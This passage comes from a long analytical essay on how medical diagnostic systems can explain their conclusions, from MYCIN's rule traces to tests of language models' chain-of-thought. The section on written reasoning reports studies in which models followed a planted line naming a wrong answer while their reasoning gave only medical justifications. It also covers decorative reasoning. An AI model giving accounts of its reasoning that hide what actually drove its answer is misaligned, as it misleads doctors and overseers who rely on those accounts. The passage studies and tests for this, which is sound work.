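The resulting twelve cells contain 20 types of answer, such as "definition", "exemplification" and "sensitivity". According to Gilbert, a typical advisory system could give two of the 20, and MYCIN's HOW and WHY commands covered another two. Most systems could not give the rest because the necessary knowledge was missing or the designers had converted it into a form the program could no longer recover it from.

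Twenty types of question are too many to require for every diagnosis, and some suit a tutor better than a consultant. Gilbert's method is still useful because designers who follow it must work out what the system has to store before they promise that it can answer a question. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, likewise list several kinds of information that an explanation facility needs: definitions of terms, facts about the subject, problem-solving knowledge, and a history of what the program did.

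The history matters because a system can produce an answer without it. Chandrasekaran distinguishes "introspecting", where the program examines a record of its own reasoning, from "concocting", where it builds a new argument for the same conclusion. A mathematical proof is like a concocted answer because it can persuade readers without showing how the mathematician found the theorem. A concocted defence of a diagnosis may be sound, but it can't show that the system overlooked a symptom. The table therefore lists records of what happened, together with the medical knowledge needed to defend it.

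| Question | What a complete answer contains | What the system must record |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounds:** From which findings, and by which steps, did you reach this diagnosis? | The findings that affected the result, where each came from, and the steps from them to the diagnosis | Every finding with its source and date; every step as the program carried it out |
| **Warrant:** Why do findings of that kind support that diagnosis? | The medical reason, such as a mechanism or the results of past cases, and its source | The reason, author, source and last revision of each rule or probability; for learned patterns, the cases behind them |
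| **Rivals:** Why this disease rather than that one? | The findings that separate the two diseases, and the point at which the rival lost | Every disease considered, the reason for each rejection, and any group of diseases rejected together |
| **Contrary findings:** Did you take this finding into account, and what does your diagnosis leave unexplained? | The effect of the finding, including "none", and a list of findings that the disease does not explain | The use made of every finding, and which findings each disease can explain |
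| **Confidence:** How sure are you, and what does that figure mean? | The figure, what it measures, and how often diagnoses with similar figures have proved correct | The calculation, and past diagnoses with their confirmed outcomes |
| **Change:** Which further finding would alter the diagnosis, and is enough known to stop? | The missing finding that matters most, the result that would change the diagnosis, and the judgement of harm behind any advice to stop | Findings not yet obtained, the effect of each possible result, and the weights given to different errors |
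| **Scope:** Is this a kind of case you are able to judge? | The diseases and patients that the system covers, and any way in which this patient falls outside them | The diseases covered, a description of the patients used in development and testing, and the result of comparing this patient with them |

People have to supply much of the warrant row, because a program can work well without it. Fennel and Johannes, in *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*, recommend writing rules in the form "IF, THEN, BECAUSE" so that experts supply the reason along with the rule. They also recommend recording who originated each rule, when it was last updated and links to the cases from which it came. For stored data, they recommend recording the source, the units and the period for which a value is valid, since an old white blood cell count can be accurate but may reveal little about the patient's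 current condition.

The rivals row mentions groups because a system can reject a disease without examining it individually. In another of Chandrasekaran's invented exchanges, a user asks why the program did not consider portal hypertension (high pressure in the vein that carries blood to the liver). The program had already ruled out circulatory diseases in general, and its strategy was to skip the special cases of anything it had ruled out. If it had recorded only the diseases it examined one by one, it could not have answered the user.

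Developers cannot fill in every row for some systems. If a neural network classifies X-rays, its developers can describe the patients whose images it was trained on and count how often it has been right, but they have nothing to enter for grounds. When a doctor asks for the grounds, the system should answer that it has no record of steps. The doctor then knows to look for independent evidence, which would not be clear from a plausible but invented list of steps.

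### Questions left off the list

The list leaves out requests for clarification, examination questions and questions about treatment because they are not challenges, though a good system would answer many of them.

Physicians using MYCIN could ask what a particular rule had contributed or what the program was doing at that moment. These questions help find faults, but a doctor who wants to know whether the patient has leukemia should not need to know that RULE116 exists. The program's strategy does matter when it determines which diseases the program considered, as with portal hypertension, and then it belongs in the answer to the rivals question. The list also leaves out Liao's category for how a model works in general. A hospital choosing a system might want a full account of this, but it would not defend any one diagnosis.

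Fischer and colleagues include questions about the doctor's own assumptions, the patient's preferences and the consequences of the recommendation. A doctor should consider all of these, but the system cannot answer questions about the doctor's assumptions. Preferences and consequences mostly concern what to do about a disease. They are included only as part of the change question, because the harm of missing a disease affects whether it is safe to stop investigating.

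Leaving out Walton's question about whether other experts agree is the hardest omission to justify. Doctors often seek a second opinion, and disagreement between two competent sources is a good reason to hesitate. But the system may not have access to the other opinion, and could at best report that one exists. If a colleague believes that the woman has leukemia, the doctor can ask the system about leukemia as a rival diagnosis. The doctor can then compare the system's reasons with the colleague's, which is more useful than knowing how many experts agree.

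### Questions nobody foresaw

Moore and Paris say that an explanation facility must handle many types of question, "some of which may not be foreseen at design time". They conclude that designers must be able to add new types easily. If they are right, a fixed list of questions looks like a mistake. Scott and colleagues had tried to anticipate every type of question a user might ask about MYCIN, but left out several that doctors would have good reason to ask.

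The usual reply would be that the seven questions are a minimum. Holding a system to account requires that it always answer certain questions, but it can answer others too. A fixed minimum also lets a hospital compare two systems, or check whether an update has made one worse, which would be difficult if each system answered a different set of questions. Moore and Paris's own experience gives this reply some support. They and their colleagues used one framework to build systems for improving computer programs, diagnosing faults in a space station and in local networks, and helping physicians prescribe treatment in cardiac intensive care. Many of their explanation strategies, including those for justifying the system's actions, carried over from one subject to another. This suggests that different subjects share a core set of questions, even if each adds a few.

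The reply works well when only the wording of a question is new. For example, a doctor might ask whether the system learned from images made on the same type of scanner the hospital uses. The designers may not have expected this, but it is a scope question, and the description of the development cases should contain the answer.

It works less well for a new kind of challenge. Suppose a doctor asks whether the company that built the system also sells the drug for the disease it keeps diagnosing. This is a reason to doubt the diagnosis, and Walton's question about trustworthiness would cover it, but none of the seven questions does. No record of the patient's case would contain the answer, either. One could add an eighth question about interests, but it makes more sense to require the manufacturer to disclose its interests once, since the answer will be the same for every patient.

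There is also a risk that developers will treat the seven questions as a complete list rather than a minimum, because they tend to build what a buyer or regulator checks. A partial remedy is to log challenges that the system could not match to any of the seven questions and have someone review the log regularly. If the same kind of challenge keeps appearing, the designers should add a question to the list and start recording whatever the system needs to answer it.

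Language models make this log more important, because they rarely leave a question unanswered. The log should therefore also include questions that the model answered fluently without support from the system's records.

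## Answering how the diagnosis was reached

The grounds question is which findings and steps led the system to its diagnosis. A program that records its steps can answer by looking them up. MYCIN did this, and its answers were faithful but tedious to read. Later designers made explanations clearer, sometimes by no longer basing them on the record. Neural networks and language models leave no record of this kind, so someone has to test their explanations from outside the system.

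### The consultation about ORGANISM-1

MYCIN's history tree placed each subgoal below the goal it served. Scott and colleagues print part of the tree for ORGANISM-1, the program's name for a bacterium grown from a patient's blood. The top goal was to identify the organism. RULE003 could help but required the organism's category, roughly its bacterial family, so finding the category became a goal one level down. RULE037 could determine the category but depended on whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. No rule could infer that, so MYCIN asked the physician in question 15 of the consultation.

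Instead of answering, the physician typed WHY, and the program moved one level up the tree. Its reply began with the line about the organism's category that Tanner criticised, but then displayed RULE037 with its conditions in two groups. The program had already established that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). It still had to find out whether the infection came from outside the hospital. If so, there was strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes E. coli.

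A second WHY moved the explanation up another level. The category mattered because RULE003 used it to determine the organism's identity. The program had already concluded that the blood culture came from a sterile source. RULE003 would compare the organism's use of oxygen with that of each member of the family and support every member that matched (.9).

HOW traced the reasoning in the other direction, from a statement back to the rule or answer that supported it. The program had numbered each statement on the screen, so the physician could type HOW 1.3 to ask how it had concluded that the organism was facultative. The program replied that RULE027 had given .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic (able to grow without oxygen), and that it had therefore settled on facultative. When the physician typed HOW 1.1 to ask about the gram stain, the program replied "You said so" and cited question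 11.

An explanation of how the system reached a diagnosis should trace the chain of rules back to a fact that the physician entered and can check against the laboratory report. If someone misread a stain, the physician can then see which conclusions depended on that reading.

After a consultation, physicians could ask about the result in ordinary English. In another printed example, the question is how the program concluded that an organism is E. coli. The reply lists three rules and the total certainty after each one, which rises from .47 to .55 to .74. It also includes the physician's own suggestion of E. coli, given in answer to question 9 with a certainty of .3. A physician who took the .74 as an independent second opinion would be counting their own suspicion twice, and could learn this only from the list of grounds.

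### Why these answers are faithful

MYCIN composed each reply from a template with blanks, such as "I used <rule> to conclude that <parm> of <cntxt> is <value>". The program filled some blanks from the physician's question and the others from the history tree, so it could not add a rule that merely sounded suitable.

The guarantee had limits because the explanations depended on what the facility's programmers knew about the rule interpreter. They had written this knowledge into a set of routines, one for each type of question, and the facility did not read the interpreter's code. A programmer who changed the interpreter but forgot to update these routines could have made the explanations wrong without changing any diagnosis. Designers can guard against this by rerunning a set of old cases after every change and comparing the explanations with the steps the interpreter took.

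A record can also contain mistakes, and the published example seems to include one. The tree shows RULE009 failing on its first condition, which requires a negative gram stain. But in the dialogue the stain is negative and the organism is a rod, so the rule should have failed on its second condition, which requires a round shape. This is probably a drawing error. A reader can catch it by checking the rule against the facts, but couldn't do so from a summary that said only "Neisseria is unlikely".

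Being faithful does not make an answer medically sound, since MYCIN would have reported a bad rule as accurately as a good one.

### What is wrong with a raw trace

Gilbert lists several faults in explanations that simply display the trace, and the ORGANISM-1 consultation illustrates most of them. The explanation has the same structure as the knowledge base, whether or not this suits the reader. RULE003 refers to "the list of members associated with the category of the organism", which describes an operation on a table, whereas a physician would say that the organism behaves like E. coli.

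Traces are also long. They can include internal arithmetic and repeat any deduction the program made twice. The level of detail is often wrong too, since a user who wants an overview gets one rule at a time and has to type WHY again for the next. Lacave and Díez add that it is very difficult to form a coherent argument from MYCIN's replies when the chain of rules is long. The replies are also the same for every user, whether a microbiologist or a surgeon who has forgotten what "facultative" means.

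A trace also covers only the case at hand. To judge whether a step was reasonable, the reader has to know the general rule and when it applies. Gilbert concludes that traces help the people who maintain the program but have limited value for most users. Wick and Thompson (1992) say much the same in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*.

These faults affect how a trace is presented but do not make it untrue, so a designer has good reason to keep the trace and change only what the physician sees first.

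### Shortening the trace or writing a new explanation

BLAH, a system that Weiner described in 1980, was an early attempt at this. It kept two views of its knowledge base, one for the system and one for what it assumed the user already knew. When a user asked for an explanation, BLAH deleted whatever was in the user's view from the trace. It then broke a complex explanation into smaller ones joined by linking phrases, and turned the result into English. Weiner worked out the rules for this by studying how people explain things to each other.

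An explanation that leaves out steps can still be faithful, because the steps it includes did happen, but an omitted step may be the faulty one. If BLAH assumed that a physician knew why an organism was facultative, it would omit the step from RULE027, including the .2 for anaerobic.

A year later, Wallis and Shortliffe worked on fitting explanations to different users. They scored rules and concepts for complexity and importance, and their program used the scores to select what to show, according to the user's expertise and the amount of detail wanted. This has the same weakness, since an expert might see fewer of the simple steps, and one of those could contain a typing error. A sensible precaution is to always show steps that have low certainty or depend on a fact the user typed in, and to let the user see the full trace with one command.

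Wick and Thompson went further and treated explaining as a separate problem from diagnosing. In their prototype, REX, the expert system passed on a set of clues about its reasoning. A filter selected some of these clues, and a second module used its own knowledge of the subject to build an explanation around them. They argued that human experts also skip most of the steps when they explain how they solved a problem, and may add arguments they didn't use at the time.

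The result can be much easier to follow, but it may cite evidence that the system didn't use to reach the diagnosis. In the case of the woman with suspected anemia, suppose the system based its diagnosis on her spherical red cells and dark urine, but the explanation module cited the panagglutinin in her blood because it made a more persuasive argument. If the laboratory later withdrew the panagglutinin result, the doctor would think the diagnosis had lost its main support, although the system had never used that result. If the laboratory withdrew the red cell report instead, the doctor might see no reason to worry, even though the diagnosis was partly based on it.

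A designer can now produce such explanations easily by giving a language model the trace and asking for a readable paragraph. This is reasonable as long as every sentence about the patient links to an entry in the trace and a program rejects any that doesn't. General medical background can stay if the system labels it as background. With these two restrictions, the explanation stays faithful to the trace and has most of the clarity that Wick and Thompson wanted.

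### Feature attribution and heat maps

A neural network has no readable trace to shorten or rewrite, so researchers have developed feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input affected the output. Two widely used methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered versions of the case, records how the classifier scores them, and fits a simple formula that approximates the classifier's scores for similar cases. SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

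As an invented example of the division, suppose a classifier scores pneumonia at 0.10 when given neither of two findings, 0.30 with fever alone, 0.20 with crackling breath sounds alone, and 0.80 with both. Fever adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.40. The breath sounds add 0.10 or 0.50, so their share is 0.30. Together, the shares account for the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.80. With 20 findings there are more than a million combinations, so real programs estimate the shares. They also have to choose how to represent a missing finding, and that choice affects the shares.

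The shares are useful, but they don't show how the findings worked together. A doctor who reads "fever 0.40, breath sounds 0.30" would probably think each finding counted separately, when neither did much without the other. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that these methods highlight influential features without revealing the associations the model has learned. A model that relies on a crude shortcut can therefore seem to reason like a person.

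For an X-ray, the equivalent is a heat map, which colours each area of the image according to its influence on the score. A bright patch over the lung shows that the area influenced the score, but not whether the network responded to a shadow, a rib, or a tube inserted because the patient was already ill.

Attribution therefore answers only half of the grounds question. It estimates which findings mattered, but doesn't show the steps that led from them to the diagnosis. Because the estimate comes from running or analysing the actual classifier, it is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards.

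### Does a language model's written reasoning match its answer?

Language models present both findings and reasoning steps in a well-written passage that researchers call a chain of thought. Several groups have tested whether these passages reflect what drove the answer, usually by changing something given in the passage as a reason for the answer and asking again.

Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions, which are written in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model gave its answer and up to five reasoning steps, and each step had to quote the exact words it relied on from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time. The answer changed in only 10 to 12 percent of cases.

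The published example shows why that may not be damning. A six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, and white blood cells with large vacuoles full of microbes. The options include Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease. One reasoning step quotes "recurrent bacterial infections". If those words are blacked out, the next sentence still mentions his several hospital stays for bacterial infections. Even if every mention of the infections were deleted, the hair and the blood cells would remain. A good doctor would give the same diagnosis without the infections, and would still be right to mention them.

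Afolabi and colleagues also report that blacking out a step corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong, and they treat this as likely evidence that the written reasoning was unfaithful. The two rates apply to groups of very different sizes. ChatGPT-5 began with 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so it lost about 4.6 right answers (5 percent of 92) and gained about 2.5 (31 percent of 8). Its accuracy fell slightly, from 92 to 90 percent.

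Their second test is more convincing because the researchers knew what had changed the answer. They added a line to each question saying that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74 to 85 percent of cases, and ChatGPT-5's accuracy dropped from 91 to 26 percent. In their written reasoning, ChatGPT-5 and Gemini never mentioned the added line. Claude mentioned it in 51 of 100 cases, but was just as likely to follow it in those cases. The researchers searched for mentions with a list of phrases and could have missed a subtle one. Even so, a doctor reading most of these explanations would have found medical reasons for an answer that came from the added line.

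In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a larger removal test with six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Google's MedGemma, on 150 MedQA questions. Each model named five clinical concepts behind its answer. They then deleted one concept at a time from the question, and the answer changed for 23.3 percent of the concepts. They conclude that the rest were not causally necessary.

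Their figures also show a limitation of the method. In a separate test, they used GPT-4o-mini to reword the questions without removing anything. Rewording changed 10 percent of MedGemma's answers and removal changed 23 percent, so removal clearly had an effect. For three of the six models, however, rewording changed the answer at least as often as removal did. For OpenBioLLM, a small biomedical model, rewording changed 51 percent of answers and removal changed 28 percent. When answers change that easily, a change after removal is weak evidence of which concept the model was using.

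The same instability might explain the paper's most striking result. Removing a concept changed wrong answers 39.8 percent of the time and right answers 21.2 percent of the time. It also changed answers more often on questions where the model was inconsistent between runs. Bolla and colleagues suspect that the models reached many of their correct answers by shortcuts and justified them afterwards. But a model is likely to be both wrong and inconsistent on questions that are hard for it, and any disturbance will then change its answer. The data seem to fit both explanations.

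In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions and looked at the reasoning text as well as the answers. Some of their edits to the questions changed a clinical detail, such as the patient's age or sex, the severity of an illness, or whether the patient had a fever. In the 11 models whose reasoning they could examine, 72.9 percent of these edits affected neither the reasoning text nor the answer. For example, when they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form, Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and recommended the same drug.

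Two physicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5 percent of them, so the models were often entitled to keep their answers. But their text seldom reflected the new detail, which does count against them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model might consider a new age, decide that it is irrelevant and not mention it, but that doesn't explain why a passage repeats a word that is no longer in the question.

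They also edited the models' reasoning by cutting it short, deleting a step or replacing a decisive word, then let each model continue to an answer. In 11 of the 14 models, accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. The nine general and medical open models were also no more accurate when asked to reason first than when asked for the answer alone.

Xu and colleagues call reasoning decorative if it does not drive the answer, as here, and unfaithful if it misdescribes what did. Decorative reasoning can still contain a correct argument that a doctor can check, but if the reasoning leaves out a planted hint, the doctor can't learn from it what really caused the answer. By this standard, the hint test is evidence of unfaithfulness, and the other experiments mostly show that the text was decorative.

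Researchers still disagree about how to interpret these tests. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of medical models that read images, warns that a model may change its answer after someone edits its reasoning simply because it follows whatever text it is given. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a paper that argues, according to its title, that a chain of thought "can be faithful without hint verbalization". Most of the models that Xu and colleagues tested are also small, and none in these three experiments is among the newest. A hospital should therefore test the system it intends to use instead of relying on published percentages.

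### Removing a finding to see whether the diagnosis moves

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate these models, and recommends the redaction test of Afolabi and colleagues as a template. The template needs a few additions to deal with the problems above. The following procedure works for any system that accepts an edited case:

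1. Run the unchanged case many times and count how often the system gives its diagnosis. A rule-based program will always give the same result, so one run is enough.
2. Reword the case without changing any finding, and count again. This is the control.
3. Remove one cited finding wherever it occurs, including places that express it in other words, and count again.
4. Replace the finding with a normal or opposite result. A missing test and a negative test are different evidence, and a system may respond to only one of them.
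5. Remove cited findings in pairs or larger groups, in case one makes up for the loss of another.
6. Remove items that the system did not cite, especially other people's opinions about the diagnosis.

A clinician should check the edited cases, because an edit can describe a patient who could not exist. If the system reports a probability, the tester should compare probabilities as well as diagnoses, since a fall from 95 to 60 percent is a large effect even when the diagnosis stays the same.

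Suppose a language model diagnoses the 32-year-old woman with autoimmune hemolytic anemia and cites her dark urine, spherical red cells and panagglutinin. Her file also contains a referral letter in which another doctor wrote "probably hemolysis" (the destruction of red blood cells), but the model does not mention the letter. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

| Version of the case | Runs that diagnose the anemia, out of 50 |
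|---|---|
| Unchanged | 48 |
| Reworded, all findings kept | 47 |
| Without dark urine | 47 |
| Without spherical red cells | 44 |
| Without panagglutinin | 43 |
| Without spherical red cells and panagglutinin | 21 |
| Without the referral letter | 26 |

The tester compares each row with the reworded case, which gave 47. Removing dark urine makes no difference. Removing either blood finding alone lowers the count by three or four, which could easily be chance with only 50 runs (the standard error of the difference is about three runs). Removing both blood findings lowers it by 26, far more than chance would produce, so the model did depend on them and was right to cite them. A tester who removed findings only one at a time would have wrongly concluded that none of the three cited findings mattered.

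The main problem is the letter, which the model's answer to the grounds question omitted even though the model reached the diagnosis in 21 fewer runs without it. That answer was therefore unfaithful by omission, although two of the three findings it cited were genuine. A doctor who thought the diagnosis was independent would be wrong, because much of the result depended on a colleague's opinion.

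A designer can use these results to correct the system's answer. It could report that the diagnosis depended on the two blood findings together and on the referral letter, and that dark urine fits the disease but had no measurable effect. This answer is based on observing the system, so the designer no longer has to trust the model's own account.

The main drawback is computing time. The seven versions of this case took 350 runs, and with five cited findings there would be 31 combinations to remove. A hospital could run the full procedure on a sample of past cases before it buys a system and after each update. For a patient in the emergency department, the system might check only the two or three findings the doctor asks about. Lacave and Díez wanted every explanation tool to let users change a finding and see the new result, and a doctor who can do that does not have to wait for the designer's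 tests.

Even a complete set of removals does not answer the second half of the grounds question. Bolla and colleagues stress that their test measures how sensitive the output is to the input and does not identify any mechanism inside the model. Two systems could respond identically to every row of the table and still reach the diagnosis in different ways. If a doctor asks a language model for its steps, the system can offer its written reasoning only as an argument for the doctor to check.

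## Answering why the evidence supports the diagnosis

The warrant question is why findings of a certain kind support a certain diagnosis. A doctor may accept that the system used a low glucose reading from the spinal fluid and still doubt that low glucose points to bacterial meningitis. Showing the doctor the system's steps won't help, because the doctor doubts the inference itself, which the system made as its designers intended.

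MYCIN could display any rule it had applied, but it stored no justification for its rules. One member of the project ran into this problem in 1975, a few months after joining, while trying to understand a rule about an antibiotic.

### The tetracycline rule

MYCIN had a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children below a certain age. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't understand why the rule was correct. He wrote an essay asking why it was so difficult to understand.

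*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) sets out the causal chain missing from MYCIN's rule against prescribing tetracycline to young children. The drug binds chemically in growing bones and teeth, a process called chelation. This discolours the permanent teeth, which people don't want, so the doctor should choose another drug. To apply the rule, the program needs only the child's age and the ban on the drug. This rule concerns treatment, but MYCIN's diagnostic rules also omitted the causal links between evidence and conclusion.

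A doctor who knows the reason for a rule also knows when to break it. If tetracycline is the only drug that could save a child's life, saving the child matters more than preventing stained teeth. Knowing the reason also helps in checking the rule's details. Clancey gives the age limit as eight in 1983 but as seven in his later papers. The rule alone doesn't show which is right, but anyone who knows it is meant to prevent stained teeth can look up the age at which the drug stops staining them.

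### Structure, strategy and support

Clancey found that MYCIN's rules left out three kinds of knowledge, which he called support, structure and strategy. His main example is a rule for bacterial meningitis, under which a patient's use of corticosteroids counts as some evidence for E. coli (.4) and weaker evidence for two other bacteria.

- **Support** is the reason to believe the rule. Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection.
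- **Structure** is how the rule's terms fit into wider categories. Taking steroids is one of several conditions that weaken a patient's defences, and the three bacteria belong to a group that is an unusual cause of meningitis.
- **Strategy** is the plan that makes the rule relevant at a given moment. Here, the plan is to look for anything about the patient that widens the range of possible causes.

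MYCIN's rules contained some of the knowledge needed to explain why evidence supports a diagnosis, but in a form that the explanation facility could not use. No entry in the knowledge base recorded that E. coli is a bacterium. One rule gave evidence for Diplococcus if the patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. Only the alcoholism was evidence, and the age condition came first so that the program wouldn't ask whether a child drank. An explanation that listed both conditions as reasons for the diagnosis would accurately describe what the program tested, but would mislead a doctor into thinking that being over 17 was evidence for Diplococcus.

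If a rule follows from a definition, from the identifying properties of a bacterium or from common knowledge, saying so is enough to justify it. Causal rules need more, and Clancey grades them using a scheme from Szolovits and Pauker. In the weakest grade, two things occur together and nobody understands the process. In the middle grade, doctors know which one leads to the other but not under what conditions. In the strongest, they understand the mechanism well. Most of MYCIN's causal rules were of the middle grade, so even a perfect explanation facility could rarely have given a full mechanism.

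A causal explanation also has no natural stopping point, and the one for tetracycline soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argues that people are satisfied once an explanation connects with something they already understand, and he wrote a small program based on this idea. It restated the findings in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the general course of an infection: bacteria enter the body, travel to a site, multiply and cause symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection. The reader still had to know that Diplococcus normally lives in the mouth and throat and travels in the blood from the lungs to the brain's lining.

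Familiarity can also make a false explanation satisfying. Teachers have long told medical students to think of bacteria "eating glucose" to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is associated with bacterial meningitis. According to Clancey, research has discredited this mechanism, but the association is real and the phrase is still a useful memory aid. A program that used the discredited mechanism to justify its diagnosis would probably convince many doctors.

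### NEOMYCIN's separate diagnostic procedure

Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which kept its medical facts separate from its method of diagnosis. Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, reports that the method consisted of 75 rules, grouped into 29 tasks, and that no rule mentioned a disease or a symptom. Under one rule, the program looked for diseases that would explain a new finding if the finding was serious enough that it always needed explaining, or if no disease under consideration explained it. The method drew on the medical facts through about 170 labelled relations, such as "caused by" and "subtype of".

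When NEOMYCIN prompted the user for a fact, such as whether the patient had had seizures, the user could now ask why and learn which disease the program was testing for and how that test fitted into its plan. The labels also distinguished causes from subtypes and preconditions, which MYCIN's rules could not do.

The rebuilding took many hours with the original rule authors, who had to help work out what each condition was for. The team also taped and transcribed interviews and classes with a physician known as a good teacher. At one point they rewrote the program's interpreter in a logic language to make its reasoning easier to examine. This made the program about ten times slower and too obscure to maintain, so they went back to the original interpreter.

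NEOMYCIN still could not fully explain why the evidence supported a diagnosis. Clancey concentrated on strategy and structure, and steered his interviews with physicians away from what he called "the bottomless pit of support explanations". A doctor could learn that the program treated one thing as a cause of another, but not how the first caused the second.

### XPLAIN and the reasons behind the code

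William Swartout worked on a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that adjusted doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The program reduced the dose if the patient's blood calcium was high. When a user asked why it needed the calcium level, it answered that beginning therapy involved checking for sensitivities and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. It could not give the medical reason, which is that digitalis and high calcium both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, and together they can cause a dangerous rhythm.

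Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, compares a program that can't give the medical reasons for its steps to someone who bakes a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. The programmers used those reasons when they wrote the code, but the code worked without them. In his solution, XPLAIN, a second program writes the code and records how it does so.

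The automatic programmer in *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) used two stores of knowledge, the domain model and the domain principles. The model held textbook facts, such as the effect of calcium on the heart. The principles held general methods, such as checking whether a patient is unusually sensitive to a drug before setting the dose. Applying a principle to a fact produced a specific piece of code, and XPLAIN recorded each step from the general goal to the finished program. A user could then ask why the program recommended reducing the dose. Medical students and fellows had asked this kind of question when they tried the old program in 1979, and it could not answer them.

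XPLAIN's explanations cite medical facts that were used to write the program. This ties the reason to the program's behaviour more closely than a note beside a rule does, because someone can change the rule and forget to change the note. The medical facts may still be wrong.

The drawback was that developers had to write down all the relevant facts and methods in a form from which a program could write code. Swartout rebuilt major portions of the digitalis program this way, but did not address several standard problems of automatic programming, such as recovering from dead ends. The work had some use beyond digitalis, because most of the principles for anticipating sensitivity to it would apply to any drug.

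### A worked example from Explainable Expert Systems

The Explainable Expert Systems project at the University of Southern California developed the same approach further. The final report, Paris, in *Explainable Expert Systems*, works through an adviser for people who write programs in Lisp. The adviser recommends replacing the command setq with the command setf to make a program easier to maintain. An ordinary expert system would contain this as a rule with no reason attached. Here, the software derived it as follows:

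1. The goal is to make the program easier to maintain. A general plan for improving any characteristic of a program turns this into a narrower goal: apply the changes that improve maintainability.
2. No stored plan matches this goal directly. The domain model divides all changes into local ones, which affect a single expression, and distributed ones, so the software splits the goal in two.
3. The model defines a change that improves maintainability as one in which the new command has a more general use than the old one. The software restates the goal for local changes in these terms.
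4. It lists the individual changes that fit the definition. Replacing setq with setf is one of them, and the software has a plan for making it.

The software saved every step. In the sample dialogue, a user who asks "Why?" learns that the change improves maintainability. If the user asks "Why?" again, the software gives the definition from step 3 and adds that setf can assign a value to any generalized variable, whereas setq works only for simple variables.

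Paris concedes that some programmers will disagree with this advice and argues that they especially need to see the reason for it. They can see from the dialogue that they are disputing the definition, since a more general command isn't always easier to maintain. The dialogue also shows a limit of the method, because the chain of reasons ends in a definition that the developers wrote and the system has no evidence for that definition. A medical system built this way would need a source for each basic fact in its model.

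The project produced only demonstration-size systems. They included the Lisp adviser, a prototype for diagnosing faults in computer networks, and another to assist cardiologists in intensive care. Paris calls capturing the complete reasoning behind a system's design "a daunting task", and the project recorded only the parts it needed for explanations.

### Causal links graded by complexity

Wallis and Shortliffe (1982), in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, stored the causal steps and let the user choose how many to see. Each concept had scores for complexity and importance, and users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program always showed the first and last concepts in a chain. It showed an intermediate concept if its complexity score was between the user's rating and two points above that rating, or if its importance score was at least two points above the rating.

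The table applies this to their example, a simplified account of how hyperparathyroidism (overactive parathyroid glands) causes kidney stones.

| Concept | Complexity | Importance | Shown at expertise 3 | Shown at expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparathyroidism | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Elevated cyclic AMP | 9 | 1 | No | No |
| Increased activity of osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | No | Yes |
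| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | No | Yes |
| High blood calcium | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Increased calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | No | No |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | Yes | Yes |

A user with expertise 3 thus learns only that the gland disorder raises blood calcium, which causes stones. If the user requests more detail, the system raises the upper limit by two points, which adds bone breakdown and calcium in the urine to the explanation.

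These links run from cause to effect, but diagnosis requires reasoning from effect to cause. When a user asked Wallis and Shortliffe's program why bilirubin compounds in the amniotic fluid suggest that a fetus's red blood cells are breaking down, it first explained that bilirubin from the destroyed cells passes from the fetus's blood into the fluid. It then warned that the inference back to the cause is less certain, and listed other possible causes, such as the mother's blood entering the fluid after an injury.

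Bayes' theorem shows why the second part matters. If a set of causes covers every possibility and only one can be present, the probability of cause *i* given the effect is

P(causeᵢ | effect) = P(effect | causeᵢ) × P(causeᵢ) / Σⱼ P(effect | causeⱼ) × P(causeⱼ)

As an invented example, suppose that 2 percent of the women tested have a fetus whose red cells are breaking down, which raises bilirubin in 95 percent of cases. Another 6 percent have their own blood in the fluid, which raises bilirubin in half of cases, and nothing else raises it. If a test finds raised bilirubin, the probability that the fetus's cells are breaking down is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.030), or about 39 percent. Raised bilirubin is more often due to the mother's blood, even though the breakdown of the fetus's cells almost always raises it.

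The program also had a separate category for findings and diseases that occur together for no known reason. For these links, it reported that causal information was lacking and described how strong the association was.

The developers had to assign every score by hand, and Wallis and Shortliffe left automatic scoring to future research. The developers also needed an expert's estimate for each inference from effect to cause, because the frequencies the theorem requires are not usually available in medicine.

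### Clancey's second thoughts

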